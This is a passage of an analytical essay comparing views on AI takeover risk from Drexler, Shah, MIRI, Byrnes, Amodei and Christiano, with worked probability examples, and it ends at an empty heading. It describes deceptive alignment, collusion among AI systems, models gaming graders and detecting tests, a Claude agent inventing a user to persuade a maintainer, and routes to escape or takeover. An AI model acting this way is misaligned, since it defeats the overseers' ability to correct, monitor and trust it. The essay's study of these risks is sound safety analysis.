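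That is plausible for people who already hold power and can tell good options from bad. Ngo's counterexample is a chief executive who can no longer improve on the advice of one AI or on the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep a chief executive, and the systems merge into one that may well have the goal "maximise shareholder value". The executive may want to stay, but the shareholders decide, and a new company can start without one. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this scenario is dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models, which is a significant concession. Someone who only chooses from a list of options may also have less control than their title suggests. Drexler allows that under time pressure a decision maker could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice".

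As for the components checking one another, the usual fear is that superintelligent systems would collude against the people who rely on them. Drexler's discussions with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990 already covered this, and Minsky urged him to publish his answer. It appeared in the 2019 report, and Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, revised it. Collusion is a problem of cooperation, he argues, and designers can make cooperation difficult:

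| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several systems compete to propose answers |
| Plots that survive a defector | Plots that one defector ruins | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have conflicting tasks |
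| Free communication | Few channels | Designers limit which parts exchange information |
| Repeated dealings in full view | Single decisions, mostly unseen | Fixed models start each problem without memories |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Each system gets only what its task requires |

These measures can be powerful. If each of ten critics has an independent 50% chance of catching a deceptive answer, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But if the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same answers without colluding, and the chance stays at 50%, the same as with one critic.

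Drexler says that the safer choices are also the practical ones, which is often true for critics and auditors but less clear for some of the other rows. Developers save money by running many copies of their best model, and agents do long projects better if they can remember earlier work and talk freely with each other. A team built this way falls in the left-hand column on several rows. Drexler's argument shows only that careful designers *can* make collusion difficult, and experiments are needed to find out how interacting agents behave in practice. The title of the 2019 chapter claims that designers can do this "readily". The revised text is a little more cautious. It adds the limits on communication, replaces "preclude" with "effectively preclude", and relies on some imperfect alignment in the individual systems.

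### Where Drexler now sees the main danger

In the same 2025 essay, however, Drexler argues that even a guarantee that a superintelligent system will behave well would not be enough, because the humans who deploy AI "might be incompetent, irresponsible, or malicious". He concludes that lasting safety requires stable defence against what others build.

Drexler (2026) takes this further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 of his essays. He still accepts instrumental convergence for systems with unbounded, persistent goals, but argues that such goals depend on design choices and don't come with high capability. He now remarks that the title of one essay, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", "drops important qualifiers, of course". A footnote lists risks that remain, including human misuse, systems that exploit flaws in how developers score them, and deceptive alignment,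 which is close to Carlsmith's worry about good behaviour for bad reasons. Drexler classes all of these as problems of engineering and governance, which shows that he considers them soluble but not how likely anyone is to solve them in time.

He gives far more space to arms races. States may risk everything to dominate through AI, although none can be confident of winning, because rivals may make secret advances, intelligence may be faulty, and the outcome of a conflict between AI systems is hard to predict. The security dilemma underlies the race, since the steps one state takes to feel safe make its rivals feel less safe.

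Drexler hopes that abundance will weaken the motive to seize resources. Suppose a country has half the world's resources, and AI is about to multiply the total by a thousand. The country can cooperate and keep its half share, or try to seize 90% and risk losing the whole expansion. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, so each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. Cooperation then gains the country ln 1000, or about 6.9 units of utility, and a successful grab adds only ln (90 ÷ 50), or about 0.6 more. If failure leaves the country where it is today, the grab is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about 8%, and the limit is lower still if failure could mean a war that destroys the country. The argument is much weaker for a government that wants as much as it can get and values resources in proportion to their quantity, because it would accept a risk of up to about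 44%.

Drexler recognises that it also leaves out fear. A country content with half may still fear what a rival would do with the other half. He adds two requirements: rivals need ways to verify each other's intentions without giving away all their secrets, and AI-driven industry has to produce defensive systems so quickly and on such a scale that attack becomes pointless. He doesn't expect governments to adopt this now, but he wants analysts to prepare plans that leaders can use when the present consensus breaks down.

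It is uncertain whether defence can win so completely, and a state with a secret lead in chips might act before that is known. A sympathetic guide to these essays, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists other questions that Drexler leaves underexplored: when people might still want agents, how economic concentration will develop, and how a world with such capabilities could fail. Economic concentration matters a good deal if the danger now lies in what people do with AI, because two governments could keep the peace with each other for decades while a handful of people in each controlled all the most capable services.

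## Shah: the argument weakens, but safety is not shown

Drexler thinks developers will have little reason to build agents with long-term goals. Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's team on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, expects people to build such agents unless someone finds an equally useful alternative. He makes a sharp case against the idea that intelligence requires goals, but he takes fairly little comfort from it.

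### From a theorem to a choice

Shah points out that coherence theorems such as the one behind the bookmaker's bets presuppose that an agent has preferences. Suppose someone will always pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum, and a plum for an apple. After three swaps they have the apple they started with and are three pennies poorer. But if they enjoy swapping, they got something they wanted for their money. The theorem implies that they are irrational only if we assume that they care about the fruit and not about the swapping.

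The same trick works for any behaviour. A machine that opens and shuts a door at random maximizes a score that gives 1 to the exact sequence of movements it makes and 0 to every other sequence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates Shah's conclusion that coherence rules out no behaviour and so cannot show that a system has goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the theorems still point to a pressure towards goals. Ronny Fernandez, in a *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Such a pressure is plausible, because a system that wastes effort on conflicting wants would get more of what it wants by resolving the conflicts. But the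 system must have some wants to begin with, and designers can resist the pressure, since it does not make goals inevitable.

This matters for what safety researchers should do. Shah first worked on how a machine could infer people's values from their behaviour, because he assumed that any superintelligent system would maximize something and that researchers had to give it the right thing to maximize. If goals come from economic efficiency instead, people can choose whether to build such systems. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he lists some alternatives. One is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It would let its owner change the instructions, even though the old task would go unfinished, because it would take into account that the owner doesn't want to be stopped. Another is Drexler's services, where one system might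 spend an hour on a plan and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and then leave notes for its successor.

### Ninety per cent

In August 2019 Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". He assumed no further help from longtermists, who give priority to the far future and did much of the early work on AI safety. He called the guess extremely rough, and said that 90% felt overconfident but still about right.

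Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Like Garfinkel, he thought developers could learn from small failures, and he expected them to fix the causes, not just the symptoms. He found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a system deceiving them before then. As evidence that researchers respond to problems, he pointed to the large amount of work on fairness that began once people noticed AI systems were biased.

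In that example, companies kept using the biased systems while the research went on, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. Doing the same would be much more dangerous if the systems tended to deceive. Shah expected developers to be more careful in that case, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. This gives them a reason to avoid dangers they believe in, but does little to restrain a developer who thinks the danger is tiny.

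Much depends on progress being gradual. Shah put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted this figure even less. Let *p* be the chance of such a jump. Even if gradual progress were perfectly safe, the risk would be 0.7 × *p*, so a total of 10% requires *p* to be no more than about 14%. Someone who sees a 50% chance of a jump should put the risk at 35% or more, even if they agree with Shah about everything else.

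His next reason was that AI systems may become easier to understand as they improve. A system trained on a narrow task can rely on features that no person would use, such as a detector for "lemon tennis balls". Concepts such as objects, causes and deception will probably be as useful to a system that has to deal with the whole world as they are to people. Researchers might then find a part of the network that responds when one speaker in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. Shah considered this reason sketchier, and progress has been slow. Six years later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that interpretability methods could not yet expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned.

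### "I don't know that it does"

Shah lists the doubt about goals last. The classic argument treats an AI system as an objective plus a general intelligence that could serve any objective. Shah thinks training instead gives a system a jumble of rules of thumb that have tended to earn reward, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible.

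When an interviewer asked why this would make AI safer, Shah answered, "I don't know that it does." He suspected such systems would be easier to correct, because people don't pursue power and survival all that single-mindedly, and others can persuade them to change their goals. But mostly it made him less confident in the existing arguments for danger. He agreed with another interviewer that a person with a lot of power can be dangerous without maximizing anything.

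Shah didn't expect the rules of thumb to stay simple, either. He imagined a computer searching for programs that play noughts and crosses. At first it finds programs with rules such as "take the centre square". Eventually it finds one that never loses because it looks ahead through every possible game. This program does its own search. Shah thought there was about a 70% chance that general AI would contain a learned search process like this if it arrived within two decades through roughly existing methods. He accepted that this was a reason to worry, because a system's skills may carry over to new situations when its intended objective does not. For example, evolution selected people for reproduction, but they now use their intelligence for many other things.

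As with Garfinkel's flawed proof, a weaker argument for danger is not evidence of safety. Suppose detectives give a suspect a 10% chance of guilt, or odds of 1 to 9. A witness then places the suspect at the scene, testimony the detectives think is nine times as likely if the suspect is guilty. The odds rise to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the witness turns out to have been abroad that day, the odds return to 1 to 9. Lowering them further would take evidence of innocence, such as an alibi. One that innocent suspects produce ten times as often as guilty ones would lower the odds to 1 to 90, or about 1%.

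Shah's doubt about coherent goals removes a reason to expect takeover, and leaves people with whatever estimate they would have had without it. For positive evidence of safety, he relies on gradual progress and on developers who fix what goes wrong.

### What the estimate leaves out

The remaining 10% covers only the risk from AI systems that optimize for goals that are not ours, according to a note in the AI Impacts transcript. A pandemic that someone used AI to start would fall outside Shah's estimate, as would a war that AI made more likely. Shah admitted that he kept forgetting another possibility, in which people slowly hand control to AI systems that do things better than they can. He said this "still seems totally possible" even if AI systems have no neat objectives.

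Earlier that year, in the comments under Shah's essay, Wei Dai had been about equally pessimistic about AI with goals and AI without them. Systems without their own goals generally need people to direct them, and people can be corrupted or manipulated, cooperate badly and cannot always be trusted. A machine that pursued the right goal on its own might avoid these weaknesses. Wei Dai added that researchers already had a body of theory about goal-directed agents, and that competition might push other designs back towards goal-directedness because goal-directed agents are efficient without extra work.

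Shah agreed with much of this but was more hopeful about the alternatives. He thought an adequate solution would probably be enough, even if nobody could state it formally. On efficiency, he replied that some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a product worse, so a safer one need not be as efficient to compete. He recognised that developers might build the dangerous version anyway if they underestimated the risk or were racing each other. On human weakness, he argued that any goal has to come from people, so a goal-directed machine would inherit their faults too.

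Wei Dai suggested that the goal could come from what idealized humans would want, that is, people whom nobody had corrupted and who could think everything through. Shah asked why real people couldn't defer to the idealized ones. Wei Dai answered that someone might corrupt real people before they had the chance, whereas an AI with the fixed goal of deferring would defer as soon as it was able. Shah accepted that this could work, and that it was unclear whether an AI without goals could do anything similar.

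Neither a fixed goal nor obedience looks safe. A fixed goal that is slightly wrong recreates the danger in the paperclip story, while an obedient system will make a corrupt ruler more powerful. Shah's 90% figure does not measure how often that would happen.

### Four per cent by 2070

In December 2021 Shah returned to AI takeover when he summarised Carlsmith's report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021). Before looking at Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises, he filled in his own and got a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He then decided that his probability for the fourth premise, that some systems would seek power and do great damage, was too low, and raised his total to about 4%. Carlsmith's estimate was 5%. Shah called the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty, and explained it mainly by his greater optimism about remedies.

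The drop from 10% to 4% doesn't show that Shah had become more optimistic, because the two estimates cover different outcomes and conditions. The later figure has a deadline, covers a single argument, and isn't conditional on longtermists ceasing to help. It also includes outcomes where humans permanently lose power but don't go extinct.

Shah's 4% estimate is about ten times Garfinkel's 0.4% and close to Carlsmith's 5%, although Shah rejects the claim that intelligence requires goals and expects AI systems to be messy. Carlsmith's argument requires only an AI that plans, and Shah noted in his summary that the definition of planning is broad enough to include human thinking. A person can therefore stop assuming that AI will be a perfect utility maximizer and still think takeover almost as likely as Carlsmith did.

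### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

The 2025 paper, with Shah as first author, is Google DeepMind's plan for making general AI safe. Shah and colleagues consider only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. They focus on systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they group the risks by the kind of remedy each needs.

| Area | What happens | Example | Place in the plan |
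|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm with AI, against the developer's wishes | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure | Main focus |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Main focus |
| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without knowing it | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | Left out, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
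| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | AI takes over more and more political and economic decisions | Left out, because most need their own remedy, often new norms or institutions |

The areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape from the company's computers. Misalignment also includes more than takeover. "Knowingly" covers any cause of harm that lies in the model or its training, so a lending system biased against a minority counts as misaligned even if it has no plans.

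The plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks for different reasons. Shah and colleagues think that severe harm from a mistake is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They make exceptions for AI that invents a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and for military systems that rivals deploy too early. They make no such claim about structural risks, which they call serious but hard for a developer to address. Their focus therefore partly reflects what an AI company can do, so it is not a ranking of all the dangers by size.

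Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, where an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't share by deliberately taking power from them. In their example, a programming system earns reward whenever people put its code into use. It learns to want its code in use, whether or not the code is good. Its developers come to trust it and give it more freedom, and it slips in a flaw that later lets it release code without review.

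This outcome requires three conditions. First, the system must be able to plan towards goals, which Shah and colleagues consider very likely as capabilities grow. Second, training must reward some unwanted behaviour, which they also think likely because it is so hard to avoid. Third, the system must develop an undesirable long-term goal. They rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, because researchers had seen AI systems learn the wrong goals but had not yet seen them learn long-term ones. So they are least sure about coherent goal pursuit, which the term "optimization power" presupposes.

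### Plausible, but not the default

Shah explained his doubts about that ingredient in an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 4 December 2025 and released in June 2026. Speaking for himself and not for Google, he said the arguments make catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but that none of them makes it the outcome to expect by default.

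One reason is the length of the tasks in training. Developers may reward a system for how well it does over a week, or perhaps a month, but they won't train it on tasks that take a year. If such a system learns to cheat, the natural prediction is that it will seek a high score by the end of the week, and taking over the world is a poor way to get one. Shah concedes that habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says nobody has an argument that rules this out. His reasoning also weakens as developers train on longer tasks, which they have a commercial reason to do if they want agents that can manage long projects.

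Shah is not very alarmed by experiments in which models scheme. Some of the models seem to be playing the evil AI of science fiction, and others are protecting values that their developers might well endorse, such as a refusal to help with harmful requests. But he isn't much reassured by how well today's models behave. He became worried about AI that reasons in ways people can't follow, and present systems mostly don't do that, so their good behavior is weak evidence about later systems.

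Shah's case still relies heavily on gradual progress. He and others worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one scale, and the scores of models released between 2020 and 2025 rose along a roughly straight line. However, he expects progress to be smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, not necessarily over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, many small steps could happen within a few months, leaving people much less time to notice and fix problems.

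Shah's account of his own industry also qualifies his earlier trust in researchers. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. He says companies care about safety but can manage only a few improvements at a time. His team is preparing for the possibility that alignment fails. It plans to treat AI agents inside the company like employees who might be hostile, requiring separate permission for each thing the agents do and using another system to monitor their reasoning.

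Shah suspects that governance may be a bigger bottleneck than alignment. If AI speeds up capabilities research, he expects it to speed up safety research almost as much, because the two are similar. Governing requires different skills, and he doubts that most people in government will want to use AI to work faster. They could then face many new problems in quick succession while working at their old pace.

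## The reply that takeover risk survives

Shah's team is preparing for AI agents that might be hostile, even though he doubts that training will give them harmful long-term goals. Other researchers rate the danger of takeover much higher than he does. They can accept that competence and goal pursuit are different and still expect the systems people build to have both. Some also think a takeover would require much less consistency than the classic argument assumed.

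### Customers want agents

The simplest reason to expect goal-directed systems is that people will pay for them. *The Problem* (2025), from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point and adds that the leading AI companies are trying to build such systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this aim by describing an AI that can carry out a task lasting weeks on its own, as a smart employee would.

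The best objection is Drexler's, that a customer who orders several weeks of work wants the work and doesn't need a system that still cares about it afterwards. Amodei's smart employee also asks for clarification when necessary, which a machine with its own agenda would be unlikely to do. But Shah already expects efficiency to favour goal-directed systems, and Garfinkel thinks there will probably be strong incentives to build planners. So they disagree mostly about how open-ended the jobs will be. Takeover becomes more plausible if companies start giving agents standing orders such as "run this subsidiary and keep it profitable" and stop reviewing what the agents do. If companies keep buying bounded jobs that a person signs off, that supports Drexler's forecast.

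### Hard tasks and persistence

MIRI's deeper reason, which doesn't depend on what customers want, is that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, even if it has no human-like desires.

Suppose an AI system has two years to build a railway. A supplier goes bankrupt, a tunnel floods, and a new government wants a different route. No initial plan will account for all this, so the system has to be good at foreseeing obstacles and getting round them. It also has to keep trying, or it won't finish the railway. People who found ChatGPT not very goal-oriented also tended to find it bad at large engineering projects, and MIRI thinks the two observations are connected. MIRI adds that OpenAI's o1 model, which planned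 further ahead than earlier models, also acted more tenaciously.

According to MIRI, the same persistence makes such a system dangerous. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who gets in the way is an obstacle, like a wall, and so is an engineer who tries to change the goal or switch the system off.

MIRI illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans at once when someone blocks them. But Stockfish also supports the other side, because it doesn't try to stop anyone from closing the program. It searches only over chess moves, and its goal ends with the game. A system can evidently be relentless within a task without pursuing anything outside it. That separation is harder to maintain in the railway project, because the system has to plan around the people who might cancel it.

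In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that even pure design work involves planning. His example is a model that predicts how proteins behave, which developers score on its average error across all the atoms. Most of those atoms are deep inside large molecules, but an engineer needs to know whether one small site will react with a particular chemical, so a model with a low average error can still be of little use for design. A working design requires something to concentrate on the few facts that determine the result, which Soares describes as planning in pursuit of an objective. He compares asking for a working plan without such planning to asking for an accurate picture of a maze that nobody has looked at.

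In his replies to the comments, Carlsmith is sympathetic but asks whether this sort of planning leads to power-seeking. Squirrels, for example, store nuts for the winter without taking every other step that might help them survive it. Carlsmith calls such behaviour "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine, and thinks of Drexler's services as something like this. He also imagines a system whose only aim is to produce, in one go, a design that a second system will rate highly. People might build the design, but nothing would have shaped it to help an AI take over.

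Soares replied that a system able to produce working plans is already close to dangerous. He added that developers could give it a single short-sighted goal only if they had already solved the hard part of alignment. He agreed that a sphexish (rigidly mechanical) way to do the most difficult engineering would deserve top priority if it existed, but he didn't expect anyone to find one.

Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. He multiplied an 85% chance that the relevant systems become feasible by a 95% chance that safe ones are much harder to build and a 95% chance that the unsafe ones permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's figure for feasibility was 65%, so timelines explain a factor of only 1.3 in a fifteenfold gap. Almost all the rest comes from Soares's view that alignment will fail and that the failure will be fatal. Even if hard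 tasks require persistence, that alone does not justify an estimate close to 77%.

Garfinkel and Drexler can therefore accept much of what MIRI says about long projects. A good contractor keeps working through floods and bankruptcies but still stops when the client cancels. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AI systems with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter. Soares doubts that anyone can build an AI this obedient in time. He thinks a system that is "deferential all the way down" would require a mastery of AI's inner workings that researchers are nowhere near having.

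Evidence of how agents respond when people cancel long jobs halfway would help to settle this. If agents resist more as they become able to handle longer projects, MIRI is probably right that one mechanism produces both the skill and the resistance. If an agent that can run a month-long project stops as readily as one that works for an hour, the skill can exist without the resistance. Amodei says that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, which supports the first part of MIRI's prediction but doesn't tell us whether they also become harder to stop.

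### Imitation and its limits

Today's language models are capable and mostly well behaved. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI designs, thinks this apparent evidence against MIRI is about a different kind of system. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) starts from the fact that an AI choosing actions at random would never found a successful company or invent a new science. He sees only two practical ways an AI could find the actions that work.

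One is consequentialism, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes says that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, produces this behaviour and is ruthless by default. It can turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a search for whatever makes happiness most probable, including drugging the person, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

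The other is imitation, in which developers train a model to predict what a skilled person would do, and the model then does it. Byrnes claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely this way, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

Byrnes doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. In the comments he imagines millions of language models in a sealed box with a simulated world, left for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would need a way to select which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that this selection has to depend on consequences, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from people. On his view, either language models fall short of superintelligence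 and another design reaches it, or developers change them until they are consequentialist too.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from consequentialism to ruthlessness. Byrnes himself says that humans built civilization through consequentialism, yet most humans aren't ruthless. He credits our evolved social instincts for this, and says that nobody yet knows how to give them to an AI. A commenter suggested that language models might already have picked up something similar by imitating us, and might keep it as reward training extends their abilities. Byrnes's answer about dilution is a forecast about a much longer process than any developer has tried.

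Since Byrnes posted this in February 2026, AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, so models can clearly go well beyond what people had already worked out. But developers can reward correct answers in mathematics, so these results may be due in large part to the ingredient that worries Byrnes. Solving problems that humans have posed is also a smaller achievement than creating new sciences.

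Shah would probably ask how long the rewarded tasks are, since rewarding a week's work wouldn't obviously train a system to pursue outcomes a year away. A useful test would compare models of similar ability that had different amounts of reward training. Byrnes's view would gain support if the models with more reward training were consistently more ruthless, and the commenter's hope would look more plausible if they kept the character they had learned from human writing.

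### A takeover without a single goal

Amodei agrees with much of the case against the classic argument. In his summary of its pessimistic version, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, power helps with most of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general. He thinks people who treat this argument as proof underestimate how often neat theories about AI turn out to be wrong. He objects in particular to its assumption that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

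Amodei says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far messier than this. Models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, from which they pick up many human-like motivations and characters, or "personas". Later training seems to select among these more than it creates a new goal. It can also teach a model *how* to do a task, which leaves less room for the model to decide that seizing power is the best way to do it.

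Amodei nevertheless lists "autonomy risks" among his five main concerns. His argument goes like this:

1. Training is unpredictable. Developers have already seen obsessions, flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating that they did not intend.
2. Some unintended behaviour is focused and persistent, and models become more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks.
3. Some of the persistent behaviour is destructive. It might harm a few individuals at first, and perhaps eventually humanity as a whole.
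4. Sufficiently powerful AI could succeed. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

A system could try to take power without having started with a plan to do so. Training on many stories about AI rebellions might lead it to expect itself to rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves extinction for how people treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the schemes would achieve.

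This argument assumes less than the classic one, which makes it harder to refute but also means it doesn't tell us how large the risk is. Suppose, for illustration, that developers produce 1,000 independent quirks over the coming years, that 5% of them are persistent, and that 1% of those could lead to a catastrophe. The chance that at least one quirk is both persistent and potentially catastrophic is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If both percentages are ten times smaller, the chance drops to 0.5%. To cause a catastrophe, the behaviour would still have to escape notice and succeed. Amodei gives no such figures, and says he doesn't consider misalignment inevitable or even probable from first principles.

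His account still requires some coherence, because the rebellious persona has to last until the takeover succeeds. But that might not be long. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, a persona that lasts one month has time for between ten months and eight years of human thinking, although factories and laboratories would not speed up to match. A system could therefore fall well short of coherent goal pursuit and still be consistent long enough to take over.

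Shah is less alarmed than Amodei by experiments in which a model seems to play the evil AI of science fiction. Amodei thinks a disaster could begin this way. He accepts that some experiments push models towards bad behaviour, but worries that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in real production environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped researchers understand the environments. Both Amodei and Shah can find support in this result, since a small flaw spread surprisingly far but was simple to fix once people understood the cause.

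Drexler would rely on other systems to catch one that rebels. Amodei doubts this would work because companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few base models, so they could all fail in the same way. Attackers may also have an advantage over defenders. Still, some of Drexler's precautions would help against personas in particular. If a model starts each problem without memories and can communicate with few other systems, a rebellious persona has little time to act.

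Garfinkel would expect smaller failures to give developers a warning. Amodei agrees that the first harms would probably be small, but he warns that developers may miss important problems before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's evaluations. When researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

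We could learn a good deal from how long a harmful persona lasts in ordinary use. If it usually disappears when the subject changes or a new session begins, Shah's relative calm looks justified, but if it persists across tasks and appears in many copies at once, Amodei's argument becomes much stronger. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice.

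### High scores and a coin flip

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and even an American president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

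A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover within a year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers moved at full speed. In that case he also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his numbers imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover more than 30% of the time. These are the rough judgements of one very well-informed person. They are far above Shah's 4% by 2070, though Shah gave that figure in 2021, when such systems seemed much further away.

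In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports the mechanism described by Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which isn't the same as teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

A simple example shows why this could get worse. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing, 0 for failing honestly and −1 for being caught cheating, and undetected cheating always passes. If the model can do the task honestly 60% of the time, cheating gives a higher average score only when the grader catches fewer than 20% of cheats. If it can do the task only 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 45%. Harder tasks therefore increase the incentive to cheat, and they are often the hardest for people to grade. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also warned that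 models detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to want.

None of this requires one stable goal. A model can learn to cheat on a programming task and a research task without having a goal that lasts beyond them. It may also treat people as obstacles during a single job, as in Christiano's example of a Claude agent that made up a user to persuade a software maintainer.

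A takeover requires more than this, because the systems have to keep control after any particular task is over. A model might come to care about high scores in general, and so want lasting control over whoever awards them. That would be a stable goal of the classic kind. Alternatively, many copies might each care only about their current score but share an interest in escaping human graders, because each new task could give its copy the same reason to keep people out of the way. The copies would then have no single long-term goal, but their motives would still have to push reliably in one direction. If their failures varied at random, as some experiments on model errors suggest they might, a takeover would be much harder to sustain.

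Christiano also expects an AI that resists control to recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting aims against each other. That requires much more consistency than cheating on a test. His mechanism explains dishonest agents well, but it is less certain that their dishonesty would lead to a takeover.

Garfinkel would expect developers to find the cheating and correct it, since it makes their products worse. Christiano partly agrees. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

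Developers could test this by training models not to use some known cheats while leaving others out of the training. If the omitted cheats became rarer too, models would be learning something like honesty, as Garfinkel's optimism requires. If only the targeted cheats disappeared, the training would mainly be teaching models which cheats their graders can detect.

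## Accidents from capable systems without stable goals

If capable systems mostly fail at random, takeover becomes less likely, but a system that runs a power station can still do a lot of damage by mistake. The accident risk depends on how such systems fail and how much harm they can do before somebody stops them.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the best-known attempt to measure the first of these. It examines whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal.

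### Splitting an error in two

Their method is to give a model the same question at least 30 times and compare the answers. Bias is the part of the error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the total that comes from variance error incoherence:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance ÷ error, with each added up over all the questions

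A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose an agent has to work out how much coolant a tank needs, and the right answer is 100 litres. On a short job, it answers 108 half the time and 112 the other half. The average is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. Each answer is 2 litres from the average, so the variance is 4. The table adds two longer jobs with the same right answer.

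| Job | Answers, equally often | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 108 or 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| Long, same bias | 90 or 130 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Long, larger bias | 100 or 140 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |

Error incoherence is far higher in both long jobs, but the consistent error hasn't shrunk in either, and in the last row the average overshoot has doubled. So errors can become more incoherent as tasks get longer without consistent pursuit of a wrong goal becoming rarer.

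Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different calculation, because the model gives a probability for each option. If *y* is the correct answer, *f* the model's probabilities on one attempt and *f̄* its average over all attempts (a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1), then:

expected error = D(*y*, *f̄*) + average of D(*f̄*, *f*)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term replaces bias², and the second is the variance.

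### Longer reasoning, less consistent mistakes

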